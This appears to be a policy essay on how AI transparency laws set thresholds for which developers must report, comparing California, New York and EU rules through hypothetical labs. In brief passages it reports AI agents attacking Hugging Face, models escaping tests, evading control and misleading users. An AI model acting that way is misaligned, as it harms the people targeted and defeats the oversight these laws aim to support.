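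Stealth Lab is the most worrying of these results. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), leading laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model.

### Purpose first, then the measure

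Legislators can give a law one broad purpose or give each duty its own. A broad purpose makes a bill easier to pass, because people who disagree about AI can all vote for transparency. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that incident reports can alert the authorities to new dangers. But different companies matter for different aims. A state that wants early warning of dangerous models should look at Stealth Lab, while one concerned about competition should look at Giant Lab. If it wants people to know how often a chatbot misleads them, Chat App matters more than Small Lab or Stealth Lab.

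Drafters can test each duty by writing a sentence that names a reader, a piece of information and a decision. For example, an emergency office needs to know within a day that a model has escaped from a test, so it can warn likely targets. A hospital needs six months' notice that its supplier will withdraw a model, so it can try out another. If drafters can't write such a sentence for a duty, it probably isn't worth imposing.

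The purpose of a disclosure duty suggests what its tiers should measure. Tiers for early warning should depend on capability, those for notice to hospitals on market power, and those for reporting error rates on reach. Lawmakers often choose a more convenient measure instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its test of spending on computing power with California's revenue test so that companies can follow one set of definitions in both states. But under the revenue test, a company like Stealth Lab, which spends heavily and sells nothing, would avoid the duties of a large developer.

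### A number, a regulator and an appeal

A purely numerical rule is predictable. Small Lab can work out before training whether its next model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, and can tell its investors what compliance will cost. The regulator needs few staff and has little opportunity to favour anyone. But the rule will still not cover Open Lab, however dangerous its model turns out to be. Designation can cover Open Lab, but it leaves every company near the line unsure whether it will be covered too.

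A law can use both methods. A company above the number is presumed to be covered immediately, and it must comply while it tries to rebut the presumption. The regulator can also designate a company below the number, but only for reasons on a published list, such as a test result or the number of hospitals that rely on the model. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this.

Designation is slow. The European Commission took about ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI first reported enough users to qualify. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of the tasks the best models can complete grows almost sevenfold in that time. Court cases take even longer, and Apple waited about three years for a ruling on whether it ran one App Store or five.

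Designation also attracts political pressure, because each decision names one company. If Giant Lab employs 20,000 people in the regulator's state, it will lobby politicians before and after the decision. Numerical thresholds attract lobbying too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and that three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, which the bill would cover, supported it. But that dispute took place once, largely in public, and the result applied to every developer, whereas under designation a company can reopen the dispute whenever its own case comes up.

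A regulator under pressure may never use the power, much as the SEC never applied its anti-circumvention rule to a vehicle like Goldman's. To prevent this, a law could let an independent scientific panel propose a designation and give the regulator 60 days to accept it or publish reasons for refusing. People could then challenge the regulator's failure to act.

The law also has to settle whether a company's duties apply while it appeals its designation. Suspending them would encourage companies to appeal just to delay compliance, but if they stay in force, a company that eventually wins may already have published something it can't take back. One compromise is to require the company to report to the regulator during the appeal but delay publication until the court has ruled. The regulator would then get Open Lab's test results quickly, and an unjustified designation would do limited damage.

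### Which companies count as one

Giant Lab could try to leave the upper tier by moving its research into a new company, keeping a 45% stake and buying all of its output. SB 53 counts affiliates together but sets no percentage for control. A fixed threshold such as 25% would be easy to apply, but some companies would hold 24.9% to avoid it. A test of actual control is harder to evade but invites disputes like those securities lawyers have over who counts as an affiliate. Drafters could presume control at 25% and let the regulator prove it below that level with evidence such as board seats or exclusive contracts.

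SB 53 also leaves unclear whose computation counts toward the threshold. One subsidiary in a corporate group could train a model to just below the threshold and another could continue the training, and each could argue that it hadn't passed the threshold itself. A law can rule out this argument by adding up all the computation that companies under common control put into one model.

Counting affiliates together can also put the wrong company in the upper tier. If an investment fund that owns a supermarket chain buys 60% of Small Lab, Small Lab moves into California's upper tier, although its model and staff haven't changed. The fund can at least pay for the extra reports. But the rule might discourage some large investors from buying small laboratories, which is another reason to base safety duties on capability rather than revenue.

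### Averages and the way out

Averaging makes a number harder to manipulate. A company would have to lose 60% of its users for a month to lower its 12-month average user count by 5%. Averaging also reduces the effect of one unusual year. Suppose Small Lab's revenue rises from $90 million to $540 million because of one large licence fee, then falls to $95 million. Its two-year average never exceeds $318 million, so it stays in the lower tier.

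However, averages lag behind rapid growth, which is common in AI. If a company's revenue rises from $100 million to $600 million and then $4 billion, a single-year test with a $500 million threshold covers it after the second year, but a two-year average covers it only after the third. Drafters could use one year's figure to decide when a company enters a tier and a two-year average to decide when it leaves. Small Lab would then face heavier duties for a year after its licence fee, unless the regulator could waive them for one-off income.

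Leaving a tier needs its own rule. If Chat App's user count moved from 46 million to 43 million and back to 47 million, a single threshold of 45 million would switch its duties off and on again. An exit threshold of 36 million, or 80% of the entry threshold as in US securities law, would keep those duties in place. But it would also give a company more reason to stay below the entry threshold if it expects that crossing would bind it for years.

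None of this suits tiers based on capability. Small Lab's model is no safer because last year's model was weak, so one confirmed test result should be enough to start the duty. The duty should end when the developer has withdrawn the model and secured or deleted the weights. Open Lab can't do that because other people already have copies, but it could stop filing updates on a model it no longer develops, provided it has passed on what it knows about the risks.

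### Smaller steps

If Chat App's full set of duties costs $2 million a year and its profit margin is 10%, compliance takes a quarter of its profit. A law that imposed all of this at 45 million users would give the company a strong reason to stop at 44.9 million. The duties could instead arrive in stages:

| Monthly users | New duty | Added yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Publish usage and complaint figures | $50,000 |
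| 10 million | Measure and publish error rates | $450,000 |
| 45 million | Pay for an outside audit and give researchers data | $1.5 million |

The last step is still large, but a company that avoids it has already published its error rates. The regulator could also phase in the audit over two years.

Splitting one large increase in obligations into smaller steps doesn't eliminate avoidance. In Ewens and colleagues' model of the securities thresholds, when a step is a quarter as large, companies up to half as far above the threshold still have reason to stay below it. Four such steps might lead more companies in total to avoid a threshold than one large step would, but each company would have a quarter as much to gain.

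Safety reporting is harder to divide, so a cheap screening duty well below the main threshold can serve as the first step there.

### When employers classified themselves

These rules fail if companies can quietly decide that they are exempt. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, leaves that decision to employers. It requires those that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to commission a yearly independent audit of how the tool's results differ by race and sex, publish a summary and notify candidates.

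The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this includes giving the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%, the law applies. If the employer changes the score to 39% and the interview to 41%, the law may well not apply, even though the software is the same. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, notes that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Applicants cannot check how an employer weights the criteria.

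*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

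These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, may have sent notices by email, or may have decided that their tools weren't covered. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covered them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

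The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. They compared how often a tool selected people from different groups. If it passed 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio would be 0.8, a common warning level in US discrimination cases. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market scored below 0.8, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination suit more than the city's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

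The study is limited because it was conducted only months after the law took effect and its sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates. But an official audit found that the city was unable to correct the employers' decisions.

The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" after reviewing the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never got through to it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,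 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. But it was unlikely to find such evidence, since most test complaints got lost. Its check of 32 companies also covered only those that had published something, so it would have missed employers that wrongly excused themselves and published nothing.

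### Registration below the line

A compute threshold is more precise than a phrase such as "substantially assists", but developers still decide for themselves whether they meet it. Even New York's register relies on this self-assessment. Large developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But a developer that wrongly decides it isn't large won't file, and will be missing from the register just like a company that has no duty to file.

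The remedy is to make companies register before they reach the threshold. Suppose the main threshold is 10²⁵ operations and registration starts at half of that. A developer between the two would file a short form stating its operation count, how it calculated that count, and why it believes the full duties don't apply. Open Lab, at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, would have to file. If its count were false, the regulator could use the form to prove a violation, which it couldn't do if Open Lab had filed nothing.

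Companies could also try to stay below the registration line, but they would gain little by avoiding registration. If the form costs $5,000 to prepare, 40 companies would together spend $200,000 a year. Registration should be free, because a fee like New York's gives companies near the line another reason to stay below it. States could share their registers. Narayan suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could presumably carry registration forms too.

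### Checking the figure

Someone other than the company then has to check its filings. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act also leaves out third-party audits.

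California has since begun to build a system for outside review. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The state would have until January 2028 to take the main steps, according to a CalMatters digest written before SB 813 passed, and the governor has told agencies to hurry. These auditors could examine Small Lab's safety tests, but that won't help if Small Lab has understated its compute and nobody asks for an audit. The law also has to provide for checks on companies that claim to be below the threshold.

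It also has to specify what the auditor can see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to decide how they access the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. A law could entitle auditors to inspect cloud bills and chip records to check compute, and to pick a sample of server logs to check user numbers. Companies could pay into a common fund from which the regulator hires auditors, so that no company can choose a lenient one. This is slower than letting companies hire their own, and the regulator may choose badly, but the auditor would no longer depend on the company for its next contract.

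Employees are an inexpensive additional check on evasion. SB 53's special whistleblower protections and procedures cover only staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks. They would leave out an accountant who notices that a compute figure is false, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect the accountant.

Random checks would be enough for most companies if the penalties were high. Suppose a false figure saves a company $2 million a year and the regulator checks a quarter of companies each year. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine is above $8 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, as in SB 53, the company would still profit even if the regulator caught it every time. A better rule would make the company repay what it saved and pay a fine that rises with the chance of escaping detection.

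### Who may change the number

Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But any numerical threshold will go out of date. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

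If only legislators can change a threshold, as in California, companies can rely on it and voters know whom to blame. But a bill can take a year and reopens every other argument about the law. A regulator can act faster, but is easier for companies to lobby out of public view. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York has given its new AI office the power to make rules. Such a power doesn't necessarily extend to definitions in the statute. An automatic formula is the hardest of the three to influence by lobbying. But if it tracked the average compute of new models, the threshold would rise as models grew, and older dangerous models would no longer be covered.

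One workable approach is to let the regulator move the compute threshold within limits set by statute, for instance between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would announce changes each July and apply them from January, so that companies could plan their training runs. Legislators would have to approve any threshold outside that range. If a sudden danger arose, the regulator could use designation, which affects one company at a time, and leave the threshold unchanged until the next review.

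### Three columns instead of one ladder

If a single set of tiers covers every quantity, a company that moves up a tier because of one quantity also takes on duties meant for another. The scheme below avoids this by giving each quantity its own column of duties. The scheme is illustrative, and its thresholds are examples rather than recommendations.

| Column | What triggers the duty | What the company discloses | Main audience |
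|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10²⁵ operations or $100 million in yearly AI research spending starts screening tests; a dangerous result starts full reporting on that danger | Tests, safeguards, internal use, incidents | Regulator, with a public summary |
| Reach | 1 million, 10 million and 45 million monthly users | Usage, complaints, error rates, then audits and research data | Users and the public |
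| Market power | $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or 10,000 business customers | Contract terms, notice before withdrawing a model, ownership and voting control | Business customers, competition authorities and the public |

The capability column is based on the idea of a limited-purpose public figure in defamation law. Small Lab's model is dangerous only for cyberattacks, so the company reports in full only on that risk. Registration starts at half the compute threshold, and the regulator can designate a company in any column.

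| Company | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Three-column scheme | Who changes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant Lab | Upper tier | Upper tier | Full duties in all three columns | Stays at the top, with new duties on reach and terms |
| Small Lab | Lower tier | Upper tier | Full report on cyberattacks; basic usage figures | Up in California, somewhat down in the EU |
| Chat App | No duties | Chatbot notice | Full reach duties | Up in both |
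| Open Lab | No duties | Training data summary and copyright policy | Registration; full report on cyberattacks if designated | Up in both, but only if the regulator acts |
| Stealth Lab | Lower tier, in practice mainly incident reports | Probably no duties | Full reports on cyberattacks and evading control | Up in both |

The biggest changes are for Chat App and Stealth Lab. Chat App has to find out how often its assistant misleads people, but doesn't have to describe how the model it rents was trained. Stealth Lab has to report to a regulator before it has any customers. Some proposals in California would move the state in this direction. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would extend the rules to more companies and to model development. The bill's spending test would put Small Lab and Stealth Lab in the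 upper tier, but Chat App and Open Lab would remain outside it.

The scheme still handles Open Lab badly. The regulator learns from registration that the model exists, but someone then has to test it and issue a designation before Open Lab publishes the weights. If that takes ten months, the report will describe a model that thousands of people have already copied. An open-weight developer using 4 × 10²⁴ operations wouldn't even have to register, and neither would a team of five that removed the safeguards from Open Lab's model. Lowering the registration threshold to catch them would cover many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones.

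Reach can also go uncounted when it is split among companies. If 20 apps with 900,000 users each run on the same model, none of them has to publish anything, although the model may reach 18 million people. The regulator would need usage figures from the model's supplier to detect this. A system like the welfare office's, with few users but many claimants, would also escape the publication requirement.

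The public would not learn who owns Stealth Lab, because the company has no market power. Yet whoever controls its votes may decide whether it releases a dangerous model. Drafters could ask for ownership details at registration, as New York does for large private developers, although this would make the columns less distinct. If Stealth Lab moved to a country with no such law and sold nothing in California or the EU, neither would have much power to make it file.

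The three columns also take more work to run than one ladder. The regulator has to make 15 classifications for these five companies instead of five, and companies can dispute each one. A state with a small AI office might do better to start with capability and reach, and leave contract terms to its competition authority.
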